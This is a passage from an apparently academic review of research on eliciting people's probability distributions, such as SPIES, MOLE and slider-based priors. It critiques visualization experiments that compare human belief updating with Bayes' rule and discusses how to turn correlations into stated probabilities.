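Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that many people put probability in a bin simply because the bin is there. In two of their experiments, some participants first marked the bins that might contain the answer and then distributed probability over all the bins. More than 60 per cent of them gave probability to bins they had not marked as possible.

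Hu and Simmons measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In one experiment, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in a distribution, some gave a 90 per cent interval and some did neither. Everyone then rated their confidence in their prediction, estimated the chance that it was within five points of the actual score, and decided whether to bet a 20-cent bonus on it. On average, participants put this chance at about 60 per cent, but only 38 per cent of the predictions were that close. People who had filled in a distribution estimated a chance about 4 percentage points higher than those who had done neither.

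Filling in a distribution raised confidence in most of ten preregistered experiments on sports results and other people's preferences, usually by a small amount, and had no effect in some. In the two basketball experiments it raised the estimated chance by about 5 percentage points, whereas only marking the possible ranges made no reliable difference. Hu and Simmons suggest that people see most of their probability near their own guess and take this as confirmation. They also replicated the wider intervals in most of the experiments that allowed the comparison, but not the carry-over effect on later intervals.

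These results make it doubtful that SPIES makes people less sure of themselves, but an analyst could still reasonably prefer it. An analyst who only wants a prior that contains the truth as often as it should may not care whether the extra width comes from real doubt or from a habit of filling bins, though this matters to a psychologist who wants to know how sure the person is. In the football experiment, the widths of directly stated intervals had almost no correlation with willingness to bet (-0.05), and widths from distributions did little better (-0.11). Confidence ratings and stated chances had a correlation of about 0.28 with betting, but they had the advantage of asking about the same event as the bet.

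Other researchers have found that the elicitation format changes the conclusion. Campbell (2024), in *Elicitations of Confidence*, found across seven studies that people who gave a distribution over all the answers at once put more probability on their favourite answer, on average, than people who chose an answer first and then rated their confidence in it. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that certainty rises with age when people assign probabilities, but not when they state quantiles or confidence intervals.

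### Cutting down a wide range

Welsh and Begg's More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE) avoids asking the respondent for numbers. It starts from a range that is deliberately much too wide, which someone other than the respondent should choose. The program draws two values from this range at random and asks the respondent which is closer to the truth and how confident she is in that choice. It repeats this with new pairs and builds a range from the values her choices have not ruled out. For example, if she is sure that the slope is closer to 0.1 than to 0.7, she has ruled out values of 0.4 and above.

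The wide start is meant to counter one cause of overconfidence. People who begin at their best guess and work outwards tend to stop at the first value that seems possible, which leaves out more extreme values they also consider possible. People who work inwards should stop at the outer edge of what they think possible. Welsh and Begg also argue that people compare values better than they estimate them, that averaging repeated judgements cancels some errors, and that seeing many values prevents any one from becoming an anchor.

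In four experiments, Welsh and Begg compared MOLE with eight other procedures on tasks that included perceptual judgements and forecasts. They report that MOLE greatly reduced overconfidence and made best guesses more accurate. The better guesses are the more persuasive result, because a procedure can raise hit rates just by leaving ranges wide. A respondent who is never confident enough to rule anything out keeps the whole starting range, which will almost always contain the truth, but a wider range alone would not make the best guess more accurate.

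The experiments compared MOLE with eight procedures that all required people to estimate values directly, so they don't show whether MOLE does better than chips or SPIES. The choice of starting range also somewhat affects the final width, much as the choice of axis does.

### People against two Bayesian calculations

The studies above involve single quantities such as temperatures, whereas Koonchanok and colleagues (2024) tested beliefs about relationships, using the device with one slider for the slope and another for uncertainty. They recruited 222 people online and gave each 24 questions. For each question, the participant set a prior, saw a sample of 7, 15 or 30 observations, rated how reliable it looked, and set the sliders again. The program drew the samples from a model with a known slope, so the researchers could measure the error exactly. They told participants that small samples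 could be noisy and let them decide how far to adjust.

For each of the 5,328 answers, the researchers also ran two Bayesian calculations on the same sample. One started from the participant's own prior. The other started from a flat prior, which treats every slope as equally likely, so that its answer depended only on the sample. Koonchanok and colleagues measured the error in each final slope as

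Δμ = 100 × (final slope − true slope) / 2

The table converts their results back into slopes. The first two rows are based on figures they report. The last two are rough estimates from the same results, combining the average error, the spread and the influence of misleading samples.

| Error in the slope | Participant | Bayes, participant's prior | Bayes, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with over- and underestimates cancelling | -0.03 | -0.02 | 0.01 |
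| Spread, after allowing for misleading samples | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Typical size, all samples | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Typical size, when the sample's correlation is 0.4 too high | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The flat prior came closest overall, which surprised the researchers, who had expected participants' knowledge to help. The average errors in the first row are all tiny, but they are not very informative because one person's error of 0.3 too high and another's of 0.3 too low average to zero. The spread is more informative, but it exaggerates the flat prior's lead because it leaves out the errors caused by misleading samples, which affect the flat prior most. With those errors included, the flat prior is still the most accurate, but by a smaller margin.

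Positive and negative errors also cancel out in the comparison of chart types. Koonchanok and colleagues conclude that participants did best with icon arrays, where the average error was -0.01, compared with -0.03 for scatterplots. But the spread of errors was 0.33 with icon arrays and 0.25 with scatterplots, so individual answers were typically further from the truth with icon arrays.

### Misleading samples

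Koonchanok and colleagues report that, as they had predicted, people did better than the calculations when a sample was misleading. A sample correlation that was 0.4 too high raised the flat-prior answer by about 0.25, the answer based on the participant's prior by 0.15, and the participant's own answer by 0.11. With an error of that size, they estimate that participants were 1.7 times closer to the truth than the calculation that used their priors, and four times closer than the one with a flat prior. About 14 per cent of samples were at least this misleading. When the sample was typical, the calculations were closer, by factors of 2.1 and 3.8. In Koonchanok and Reda (2024), *Could Humans Outshine AI in Visual Data Analysis?*, a preliminary version with 74 participants, the calculations were also more accurate overall because misleading samples were less common.

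These ratios also compare average answers, in which individual errors can cancel out. The last row of the table estimates the error of a single answer, and there the participants' advantage disappears. Intuition about a strange sample may therefore help when many people's judgements are averaged, but probably not when the judgement comes from one analyst. Koonchanok and colleagues acknowledge that individual answers varied much more than the calculations did.

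A second experiment, with 148 people and only scatterplots, halved or doubled the uncertainty in the models that produced the samples. Koonchanok and colleagues had expected the gap between people and the calculations to close when uncertainty was high, but it stayed about the same.

### A truth made from other people's answers

As in their 2023 experiment, Koonchanok and colleagues took the "true" slopes from popular opinion, not from real data. They had 61 other online workers answer 40 questions on the same device and averaged the answers. They then chose 24 of the questions, six with positive relationships, six with negative ones and twelve with relationships close to zero. For example, the "true" slope for alcohol consumption and stress was 0.394, the workers' average answer.

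Participants therefore counted as accurate if they agreed with the crowd. If the real slope for alcohol and stress were 0.1, a doctor who knew this and answered accordingly would have an error of about 0.29, as large as the typical participant's.

This matters most for the result on misleading samples, because every sample came from a model built on popular opinion, so a sample that contradicted popular opinion was always misleading. Outside the experiment, some surprising samples are right, and a person who dismisses them will stay wrong. The study shows that common sense protects people from bad data when common sense is correct. Participants resisted misleading samples better on questions where the 61 workers had agreed most. A sample 0.4 too high moved them by about 0.08 on those questions and 0.14 on the others.

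Using the same device to measure the truth and to collect the answers also hides any error in the device. Suppose the slider shifts every answer a tenth of the way towards zero. Workers who believe the slope is 0.5 will set 0.45, and the researchers will record 0.45 as the truth. A participant with the same belief will also set 0.45 and appear to be exactly right.

The design is still useful for studying how people learn from a sample, because the model that produced the sample is known. It can't show whether priors elicited on the device are accurate about the world.

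### What the uncertainty result means

Koonchanok and colleagues also conclude that participants were overconfident. They compared each final uncertainty setting, σ, with the average σ of the 61 workers:

Δσ = 100 × (final σ − true σ) / 0.6

The reported values are 33.1 for participants, 24.7 for the calculation with participants' priors, and -9.15 for the flat prior. Under the formula, a positive number means more uncertainty than the truth, so participants would be underconfident.

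The paper's chart mostly settles the direction. Its axis shows −Δσ, so a positive number means too little uncertainty, which matches the text. Bayes' rule also supports this reading. If the formula's sign applied, the σ calculated with a participant's prior would be about 0.2 larger than the σ calculated with a flat prior. But with a normal model and the same sample, adding a prior can only reduce uncertainty.

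The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, which is still a puzzle. On the formula's scale, 33.1 means that participants set σ about 0.2 below the truth on average. The true σ averaged 0.18 across the four questions for which the paper and its preliminary version report it, and it was below 0.2 on three of them. The slider stops at zero, so nobody could have been 0.2 too low on those three. The numbers would make sense if the researchers had divided by the true σ instead of 0.6, since participants would then have set about 0.12 when the truth was 0.18, but the paper describes no such scale.

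Even a correct figure would not show overconfidence in the sense of poor calibration. The 61 workers gave their uncertainty without seeing any data, whereas participants gave their final answers after seeing a sample, which should have made them more certain. A proper test would count how often participants' ranges contained the true slope. The screen in the preliminary version described the range as one that would contain the slope "85% of the time", so a well-calibrated participant's ranges should have contained it in about 20 of the 24 questions. If participants' typical error was 0.29 and they set σ at 0.12, their ranges would have contained the true slope only about 45 per cent of the time.

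The slope results offer separate evidence that participants' priors were too narrow, since using those priors made the estimates worse. A poor prior does little harm if the person knows that it is poor. Suppose a respondent's best guesses are typically 0.4 from the truth and a sample's estimates are typically 0.2 from it. If she reports a standard deviation of 0.4, Bayes' rule gives her prior a fifth of the weight, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 0.18, slightly better than the sample alone. If she reports 0.2, her prior gets half the weight and the typical error rises to 0.22, worse than the sample alone. The estimates could also have worsened if the calculation treated the samples as less reliable than they were, which would give the priors too much weight. And since the true slopes were the crowd's opinions, a participant who confidently and correctly disagreed with the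 crowd would also have made the estimates worse.

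## Testing belief revision against Bayes' rule

A person whose prior is far too confident can still learn from data exactly as Bayes' rule requires, though her beliefs will change less than a better-calibrated person's would. Researchers can therefore study how she revises her beliefs without knowing whether they are accurate, by comparing her belief after seeing data with the normative posterior implied by her own prior.

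For a proportion, the calculation only involves adding counts. Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, describe a person who guesses that about 10 per cent of residents in American assisted living centres have Alzheimer's disease. She is as unsure as if she had met ten residents, one of whom had it. Her prior is a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 10. She then sees data on 1,000 residents, of whom 420 have the disease:

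α = 2 + 420 = 422

β = 10 + 580 = 590

Her normative posterior has a mean of about 42 per cent, so the data should almost completely replace her guess.

Under Bayes' rule, α + β grows by the number of people in the sample, so a researcher can also use the change in a person's α + β to work out how large a sample their answers imply. If α + β was 20 before the data and 61 afterwards, the person treated the sample as if it contained 41 people, whatever its real size. The experiments also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the person's final distribution is from the normative posterior. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

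### Fifty people and one survey

In their first 2019 study, Kim and colleagues asked 50 people online what proportion of women in the tech industry feel that mental health often affects their work. Each person gave a most likely value, then the probability that the truth lay within a quarter of that value on either side. After seeing a chart of survey results, they answered both questions again.

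Suppose a participant guesses 40 per cent, her prior carries as much weight as a sample of 30 people, and the survey finds 17 per cent among 158 people. Under Bayes' rule, her updated estimate should be about 21 per cent. An answer of 18 would give too much weight to the data, and 30 too much to her prior.

In the experiment, 44 per cent of participants (22 people) overweighted the data and 34 per cent (17 people) overweighted their prior, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another 18 per cent moved away from the data, which no weighting of prior and data can explain, so some of them may have misread the chart or the question. Only 4 per cent came within one percentage point of the normative answer, but people who prefer round numbers would often miss such a narrow range.

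When Kim and colleagues averaged everyone's α and β, the combined posterior was close to the normative one, with a divergence of 0.11, compared with an average of 3.31 for individuals. They suggest that people reason from a few values sampled from their beliefs instead of the whole distribution, which would make individual answers erratic but the average about right. Random errors in using the device would produce the same pattern.

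Their averaging method also gives confident people more influence. If nine people each have a prior worth a sample of 10 people and the tenth has a prior worth 1,000, the combined prior is worth 109, and the tenth person contributes 92 per cent of it.

### Sample sizes of 158 and 750,000

In their second study, Kim and colleagues tested whether these results depended on the elicitation technique. They assigned 800 people to one of four techniques. Some participants gave a best guess and a probability, as before. Others placed 100 balls in bins five percentage points wide. The rest gave five example values with a confidence rating for each, either by typing them or by clicking on a grid of icons. Half of each group saw the survey of 158 people, and half saw data on dementia among 750,000 residents of assisted living centres.

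The technique had no consistent effect on how close people came to the normative posterior. Sample size had a large effect, because people hardly took it into account. The median implied sample size was about 41 for the survey of 158 and about 52 for the data on 750,000. People's best guesses were about right on average, but after seeing the larger dataset nearly everyone was far more uncertain than Bayes' rule implies. This also happened when Kim and colleagues switched the sample sizes between the two topics, so the topic was not the cause.

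The chart may have contributed to this. In the larger dataset each icon stood for 600 residents, so the picture did not look like stronger evidence.

The devices also made it hard to express near-certainty. Suppose the chart shows 42 per cent, and the researcher asks how likely the truth is to lie between 31.5 and 52.5 per cent. With data on 750,000 residents, the correct answer is 100 per cent to many decimal places. An answer of 99, perhaps given because 100 sounds arrogant, corresponds to a sample of about 150 residents, and an answer of 95 to about 85. With balls and bins, the narrowest possible answer puts every ball in one bin. If the analyst spreads those balls evenly over the bin, this corresponds to a sample of at most about 1,200 residents.

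When someone typed or clicked the same value five times, there was no spread from which to fit a distribution, so Kim and colleagues assigned a uniform one. If they did this for answers given after people saw the data, they treated a person who was certain of 42 per cent as someone who knew nothing. They also report an analysis that handles such answers in other ways, and more than 85 per cent of people who used these techniques gave usable distributions.

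People's reluctance to report near-certainty may partly reflect their actual beliefs. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024), a theoretical paper on belief updating, lists "extreme belief aversion" among the known departures from Bayes' rule. The elicited distributions alone can't show whether a person avoids being nearly certain or only avoids reporting it.

### How a faulty device makes people look irrational

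Suppose the respondent from the earlier examples uses a device that doubles every spread, so it records her prior standard deviation of 0.2 as 0.4. After the survey of 36 people, she correctly moves her estimate of the slope from 0.4 to 0.25, but the researcher expects 0.16 and concludes that she is revising her opinion too little. The device also records her final standard deviation of 0.14 as 0.28, while the researcher expects 0.18, so she looks too unsure as well. The researcher would infer that she treated the 36 people as if there were only nine.

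Doubling every spread divides the implied sample size by four. The median of 41 in Kim and colleagues' study is about a quarter of 158, so this error could explain the entire shortfall for the smaller survey. But it can't explain the result for the larger dataset. A device that doubled spreads would give an implied sample size of nearly 190,000 for 750,000 residents. To give an implied sample size of 52, it would have to multiply spreads by about 120.

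Both results would fit a lower limit on the spread of the distributions people draw. A sample of 41 implies a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points around a share of 17 per cent, and a sample of 52 implies about 7 points around 42 per cent. If people rarely draw anything narrower than that, their distributions will look the same for every large sample.

Random errors in measuring the prior make people appear to give it less weight than they do. If only 61 per cent of the variation in recorded best guesses reflects real differences in belief, people who give their prior a weight of 50 per cent will appear to give it about 30 per cent.

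### Displays that show the uncertainty

Kim and colleagues' third study in 2019 tested whether a better display would help. Some participants saw the usual chart, and others saw an animated one that showed a new possible result every 400 milliseconds. Everyone typed example values. Half had stated a prior first, and for the others the researchers used the average prior from the second study.

The animation reduced the divergence from the normative posterior by about 14 per cent, whereas the divergence was nearly five times as large for the 750,000 residents as for the survey of 158. The table shows the median implied sample sizes.

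| Real sample | Usual chart, second study | Usual chart, third study | Animated chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 41 | 97 | 166 |
| 750,000 | 52 | 216 | 734 |

The animation brought the median for the smaller sample close to the truth, but the median for the larger one was still about a thousand times too small. The figures in the table also depend heavily on the method. Both studies used the same usual charts, but the medians for these charts are two to four times as high in the third study, which used only typed examples and gave some people a prior instead of using their own.

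Kim and colleagues followed this up in 2020 with 4,800 people. They used survey samples of 158 and 5,208 and two topics, dementia in assisted living centres and Americans' views on late abortion. People stated a prior by typing a best guess and dragging the ends of a 95 per cent interval around it. Some then saw only the survey's percentage and sample size, while others also saw a shaded interval around the percentage. A third version added a sentence comparing the data with the person's prior, for example that the prior held twice as much information. The last version showed each person the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for their prior and the data.

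In most conditions, the most common result was a posterior mean within two percentage points of the normative one. This is limited evidence of good reasoning, because a person who ignores her prior and copies the survey result can also come that close. Suppose she guesses 30 per cent, with a prior that carries as much weight as a survey of 30 people, and then sees a survey of 158 people that finds 42 per cent. The normative answer is 40.1 per cent, so copying the 42 still counts as close. With a survey of 5,208 people, the normative answer is 41.9 per cent, almost the same as the survey result.

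The spreads of people's beliefs matched Bayes' rule less well. Most people remained more uncertain than the rule implied, but about 30 per cent of those who saw the small samples were too certain, compared with fewer than 17 per cent of those who saw the large ones.

Showing people their normative posterior improved their answers for both dementia samples and for the small abortion sample. For the small dementia sample, a randomly chosen person who saw the posterior was closer to the normative answer than a randomly chosen person who saw only the shaded interval about 59% of the time. Some people may have copied the answer they were shown. For the large abortion sample, neither the sentence nor the posterior helped.

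Distrust may be the reason. In a preliminary test, 200 people picked the abortion figures as the most likely of six datasets to have been manipulated, and the dementia figures as the least likely. In the main experiment, people who saw the abortion data overweighted their prior more often. But the normative posterior assumes that people take the data at face value. If the respondent in the schooling example thought there was an even chance that the survey was worthless, and the result didn't change her suspicion, she should move to about 0.33 instead of 0.25. A researcher who hadn't asked whether she trusted the survey would wrongly conclude that she had overweighted her prior.

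### Evidence that contradicts the prior

In their second and third studies, Karduni and colleagues elicited beliefs about correlations with Line + Cone. They compared each person's final answer with three predictions: that she would not change her mind, that she would apply Bayes' rule to her own prior, and that she would apply it to a flat prior.

In the second study, 212 participants saw samples of 100 points for ten pairs of variables. The first five samples appeared as plain scatterplots. The other five also had a line showing the most likely correlation, a cone showing the 95 per cent interval, or an animated version of that interval. The flat prior generally predicted people's final answers best.

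Most of the earlier samples agreed with what people already believed, so Karduni and colleagues ran a third study with 267 people in which the program generated data based on each person's prior. The true correlation was either 0.25 or 1.0 away from their best guess, and the sample contained 10 or 100 points. Someone who guessed 0.6 might see data from a correlation of -0.4. The flat prior again predicted people's answers best, so people seemed to give their own priors too little weight.

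The ambiguity about what the edges of the cone mean could explain this result. Suppose a respondent sets the line at 0.5 and the edges of the cone at 0.2 and 0.8, then sees ten points with a correlation of -0.5. If the edges mark a 95 per cent interval, she should move about a quarter of the way, to roughly 0.24. If she meant a range that would contain the truth about two times in three, she should move more than halfway, to roughly -0.1. If she does, a researcher who assumed 95 per cent will conclude that she neglected her prior.

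People may also have copied the display. The line and cone on the charts showed exactly the flat-prior answer, in the same form in which people gave their own. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the flat prior also predicted people's best guesses better after plain scatterplots. With the scatterplots, however, people reported moderate correlations as more extreme than they were, and misreading the data can look like misusing the prior.

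A respondent can also reasonably abandon her prior after a big enough surprise. If her prior has a standard deviation of 0.15 and she sees 100 points with a correlation of -0.5, the result is about six standard deviations from what she expected. Under Bayes' rule with a normal prior, she should take a weighted average of her prior mean and the observed correlation. A sensible person might instead decide that she had misunderstood the question or the topic.

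By contrast, Kim and colleagues (2019) found that a model using people's own priors predicted their answers better than one using a flat prior. They did not design their data to contradict each participant, which may explain the difference.

People who saw the cone changed their beliefs less when the data contradicted their priors. For each 1.0 of distance between their prior and the data, their best guess moved by about 0.61, compared with about 0.73 for people who saw the line alone. People's own priors predicted their answers to contradictory data as well as the flat prior did only when they saw the cone. Karduni and colleagues had expected uncertainty displays to reduce belief change, partly because of confirmation bias, but they suggest that the cone may instead have helped people strike the right balance between their priors and the data. People who saw the cone also became more certain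 than those who saw only the line, even though the cone was meant to show uncertainty.

### Designs that separate device errors from reasoning errors

One way to tell a faulty device from faulty reasoning is to test several moderate sample sizes, such as 10, 40, 160 and 640. If the device doubles every spread, the implied sample size will be a quarter of the real one at every size. If people can't or won't draw narrow distributions, the implied sample size will rise at first and then level off. If they ignore sample size, it will be flat from the start. Samples of 158 and 750,000 are too far apart to show whether people ignore sample size or just have a lower limit on the spread they draw.

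Researchers can also test belief revision by giving people a prior that the researcher already knows. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed people a grid of 100 black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. The computer then picked a square at random, and a test that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time indicated its colour. Participants stated the probability that the square was white before and after seeing the test result. If 70 squares are white and the test is 80 per cent accurate, Bayes' rule gives 90 per cent after a "white" result and 37 per cent after a "black" one, whatever prior the participant reported.

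Results that go against the prior are especially useful here. An economic model of updating by Grether, from 1980, gives separate weights to the evidence and the prior:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

Under Bayes' rule, c and d are both 1. A person underweights the evidence if c is below 1 (conservatism) and underweights the prior if d is below 1 (base-rate neglect). The table shows the answers for 70 white squares and an 80 per cent accurate test.

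| | After "white" | After "black" |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (c = 1, d = 1) | 90% | 37% |
| Conservatism (c = 0.5, d = 1) | 82% | 54% |
| Base-rate neglect (c = 1, d = 0.5) | 86% | 28% |

After a "white" result, both errors make the answer too low. After a "black" result, they push it in opposite directions.

Chan and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the prior and less to the test when they had seen the grid for longer and were surer of the proportion. Under Bayes' rule, this certainty should have made no difference, because someone who thinks that 60 or 80 white squares are equally likely should give the same answers as someone who is sure of 70. Everyone did the version with the shorter viewing time first, so practice may have contributed.

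People may also fail to absorb a prior that a researcher gives them. Karduni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues in which participants gave the prior they received less weight than Bayes' rule requires. A belief just formed from a grid may work differently from an existing opinion about schooling and income.

A researcher can also look for violations that no error in measuring the prior could produce. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person sees the same pieces of evidence should not affect her final belief. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Reshidi in which it did affect final beliefs. If a researcher randomises the order, both groups have the same priors on average and use the same device, so a difference between their final beliefs must come from how they revised them.

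### Whether stating a prior changes later judgement

Most people never state a prior before they read a chart. If stating one changes how people judge the data, the results of these experiments apply only to people who state a prior first.

Koonchanok and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment with 80 people, half of whom set a prior first. Each person answered 16 questions, each based on a sample of data. Fourteen of the samples had nine points, and six of those 14 were misleading. The other two samples had 40 points. A coder classified participants' descriptions of each relationship as positive, negative or no relationship, without knowing which group the participants were in.

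Accuracy was 54 per cent among people who had set a prior and 44.5 per cent among the others, a difference of about one and a half questions out of 16. Of the relationships reported by those who had set a prior, 47.2 per cent did not exist, compared with 53.5 per cent for the others.

Half of the questions had no true relationship, so answering "no relationship" every time would have scored 50 per cent, better than the average person who had not set a prior. Setting a prior might therefore have helped simply by making people more sceptical. But the benefit was about the same for questions with a real relationship, where scepticism would have lowered accuracy. It was also no larger for misleading samples, although Koonchanok and colleagues had expected a prior to help especially with those.

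The more serious objection is that the true answers came from popular opinion, which people call to mind when they set a prior. A question had a true slope of 0.5 if the online workers' average belief was above 0.26, -0.5 if it was below -0.26, and zero if it was within 0.12 of zero. Koonchanok and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest repeating the study with truths that contradict common belief. They also based their 2024 experiment on popular opinion, so it doesn't resolve the problem.

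The odds of calling a 40-point sample reliable were about a third as high among people who had set a prior as among those who had not, as one would expect if they relied more on their own opinion. This estimate rests on only two large samples per person, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.12 to 0.82. A follow-up with 120 people used eight large samples each, but everyone in it set a prior, so it can't show whether setting one reduces trust.

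The follow-up tested two additions to the chart. One version coloured the points that fell far from the line the person had set, and another shaded the band in which new points would probably fall. Neither addition improved accuracy or made people trust large samples more.

Other studies have found that stating a prior has little or no effect. In Kim and colleagues' third 2019 study, it reduced divergence from the normative posterior by about 4 per cent, with an interval from a 14 per cent reduction to an 11 per cent increase. But in their 2020 experiment, groups that had stated a prior came closer to Bayes' rule. In both studies, the researchers had to judge participants who had not stated a prior against one that came from other participants, which could make those who had not stated one look less rational even if they reasoned equally well.

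Stating a prior doesn't seem to make data more persuasive either. In *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative*, Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda studied how people's attitudes change after a data story on a provocative topic. According to the review *Telling stories with data* (2023), eliciting people's beliefs first did not increase the change. This is compatible with the benefit Koonchanok and colleagues found, because people can read a chart more accurately without changing their attitude to the issue.

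### Asking again five minutes later

People who give their posterior straight after seeing a chart may only be reporting what it showed. Gupta, Karduni and Wall (2023), in *Belief Decay or Persistence*, expected beliefs to drift back towards the prior after a delay. They used Line + Cone to ask 101 people about three relationships, including the one between education and income. Participants stated a prior, saw 50 data points showing the opposite trend, and gave a posterior. They then played Tetris for five minutes and stated their belief again.

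They found no significant drift towards the prior, and people with stronger priors were no more likely to drift. This is mild evidence that participants had done more than copy the chart. But five minutes is short, and some people may have remembered where they had put the line.

Gupta and colleagues asked people to explain their answers and classified 118 of the 303 responses as cases where the person had accepted the data and stayed with them. In 28, people returned to their prior because they felt more sure of it or had begun to doubt the data, and in 12 they had forgotten the data. One wrote, "I couldn't remember my response after viewing the data on the scatter plot".

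Six people moved back towards their prior on all three topics, four moved further towards the data on all three, and five did not move on any. If each person's direction on each topic were random, with the three outcomes equally likely, about four people would fall into each of these groups. The study therefore gives little evidence that some people habitually move back towards their prior and others don't.

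Many participants also doubted the charts. They thought it likely or very likely that someone had manipulated the data in 153 of the 303 charts, and unlikely in only 46. Their suspicion was justified, because the program had made up the data in every chart to contradict them.

More than half of the individual posteriors shifted by over 0.1 in the five minutes, although the average changed little. This suggests that a single setting of the line varies by roughly 0.11, slightly more than the 0.08 that Rensink and Baldridge's observers showed when they matched scatterplots. Part of the movement must be real changes of mind, but a researcher who compares one setting with the normative posterior will count all of it as a departure from Bayes' rule.

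## Graphical answers compared with stated probabilities

People who set a line twice within five minutes often put it in different places, so a researcher may want to check the line against another kind of answer. A stated probability is the easiest to collect, but it is hard to compare with a tilted line because it is a percentage and the line gives a correlation.

### From a correlation to a percentage

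Suppose the researcher picks two people at random and asks the respondent how likely it is that the one with more schooling also has the higher income. If schooling and income are jointly normal with correlation r, the right answer is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula follows from the gap between the two people's schooling and the gap between their incomes, each divided by its standard deviation. These gaps also have correlation r, so the income gap equals r times the schooling gap plus √(1 − r²) times an independent standard normal variable z. The schooling gap is also standard normal, so on a plot of the schooling gap against z, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The schooling gap is positive on one half of the plot, and the income gap is positive on another half, rotated from the first by arccos(r). Both gaps are positive where the halves overlap, in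 a wedge of angle π − arccos(r), and both are negative in an equal wedge on the opposite side. The gaps therefore have the same sign with probability (π − arccos(r))/π, which equals the formula above.

A correlation of 0.5 should therefore go with a stated 67 per cent. To go the other way, the researcher uses

r = sin(π × (P − 1/2))

The long right tail of real incomes matters little because the question depends only on who earns more. The formula still works if an increasing transformation of income, such as the logarithm, makes the two variables jointly normal, and r is then the correlation on the transformed scale.

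The percentage reflects only the centre of the respondent's prior. Someone who is certain that the correlation is 0.3 should say 60 per cent, and so should someone who thinks it equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. A researcher can use the answer to check where a person set the line on Line + Cone, but not how wide they made the cone.

The answer also depends on which two people the respondent imagines. If each year of schooling adds 400 dollars a month and individual incomes scatter around the line by 3,000, the correlation is about 0.32, and in a random pair the person with more schooling has a 60 per cent chance of earning more. That chance is 65 per cent if the two have 16 and 12 years of schooling, and 77 per cent if they have 18 and 10. A respondent who pictures a graduate and a school-leaver may therefore say 65 per cent, which the researcher will convert to a correlation of 0.45.

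Rounding a stated probability can noticeably change the correlation inferred from it. Answers of 60 and 65 per cent, five points apart, convert to correlations of 0.31 and 0.45, a difference larger than the variation of about 0.11 in people's settings of a line.

The two kinds of answer can also err in opposite directions. Suppose the respondent believes the correlation is 0.5. If she shades her percentage towards 50, giving 50 a weight of 0.2, she will say 63, which converts to a correlation of 0.41. If she also sets lines too steeply, as people do when they fit points by eye, she might draw a line that implies 0.6, and the researcher could mistake one belief for two.

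### Other questions about dependence

Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, review how analysts ask experts to state dependence as a number. The table shows the answers a consistent person should give to several of these questions if the two variables are jointly normal.

| Question | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
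| Chance that the person higher on one variable is higher on the other | 50% | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| Chance that a person is above the median on both | 25% | 30% | 33% | 40% |
| Chance of being above the median on one, given above the median on the other | 50% | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| Chance of being in the top 5 per cent on one, given the top 5 per cent on the other | 5% | 14% | 24% | 50% |
| Likeliest percentile on one, given the 84th percentile on the other | 50th | 62nd | 69th | 79th |

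Statisticians call the first row the concordance probability. Werner and colleagues' formula for it compares two cases, as in the table, but their sample question has the expert compare the two variables with each other, which makes no sense for years and dollars.

The first and third rows are identical, so a researcher can ask both questions and check whether the answers agree. Experts often confuse a conditional probability with its inverse, as when doctors mix up the chance of a positive test given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive test. The two usually differ a lot. If 30 per cent of people have a degree, 10 per cent have a high income, and 20 per cent of graduates have a high income, then 60 per cent of people with high incomes are graduates. The third row also splits both variables at their medians, which makes the two probabilities equal, so confusing them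 does not change the answer.

The same equality can be used to test for another bias. In an experiment described by Werner and colleagues, Tversky and Kahneman (1980) asked whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equally likely, and 75 participants said so, but 69 thought the girl's blue eyes were more likely and 21 the mother's. People seem to find it easier to reason from cause to effect. A respondent who thinks that schooling causes income may therefore give a higher chance of high income given long schooling than of long schooling given high income, though her belief about the correlation implies that the two are equal. Drawing a line on a chart avoids this bias, since the correlation is the same in both directions.

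People tend to make a different mistake with the last row. If a man's weight is one standard deviation above average and the correlation between weight and height is 0.5, the best guess for his height is half a standard deviation above average, or the 69th percentile. People tend to guess close to a full standard deviation, as if they were converting from one scale to the other. Someone who says "80th percentile" when she means 69th will be recorded as believing the correlation is 0.84.

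Some of these questions elicit beliefs that a line can't express. In a Dutch study that Werner and colleagues describe, experts estimated how often rain in Rotterdam that lasted longer than its 95th percentile, about 4 hours, also exceeded the 95th percentile for amount, about 6 millimetres. With a correlation of 0.5, the normal model implies 24 per cent. An expert who thinks that very long rains are nearly always heavy might answer 60 per cent, and still answer 67 per cent to the question about medians. No single correlation in the normal model fits both answers, and an engineer who designs a tunnel for extreme rain cares mainly about the first.

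### Which numerical questions work best

Analysts can also ask for the correlation itself. A comparison by Clemen and colleagues in 2000 found that people did this well, even though nobody observes a correlation directly. Asking for conditional or joint probabilities was among the worst methods, both in coherence (whether the answers could all be true together) and in accuracy against real data. Werner and colleagues note that several other researchers disagree about direct correlations. They suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, because the favourable studies used familiar pairs such as height and weight or shares and stock market indices. Weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback on correlations, also learn to judge them accurately. There is less reason to expect the same from members of the public who are asked about tax rates and poverty.

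Practitioners have not followed the evidence. An earlier review by Werner and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the case studies in which experts judged dependence used Bayesian networks. These models take conditional probabilities as their input, so experts were most often asked for conditional probabilities.

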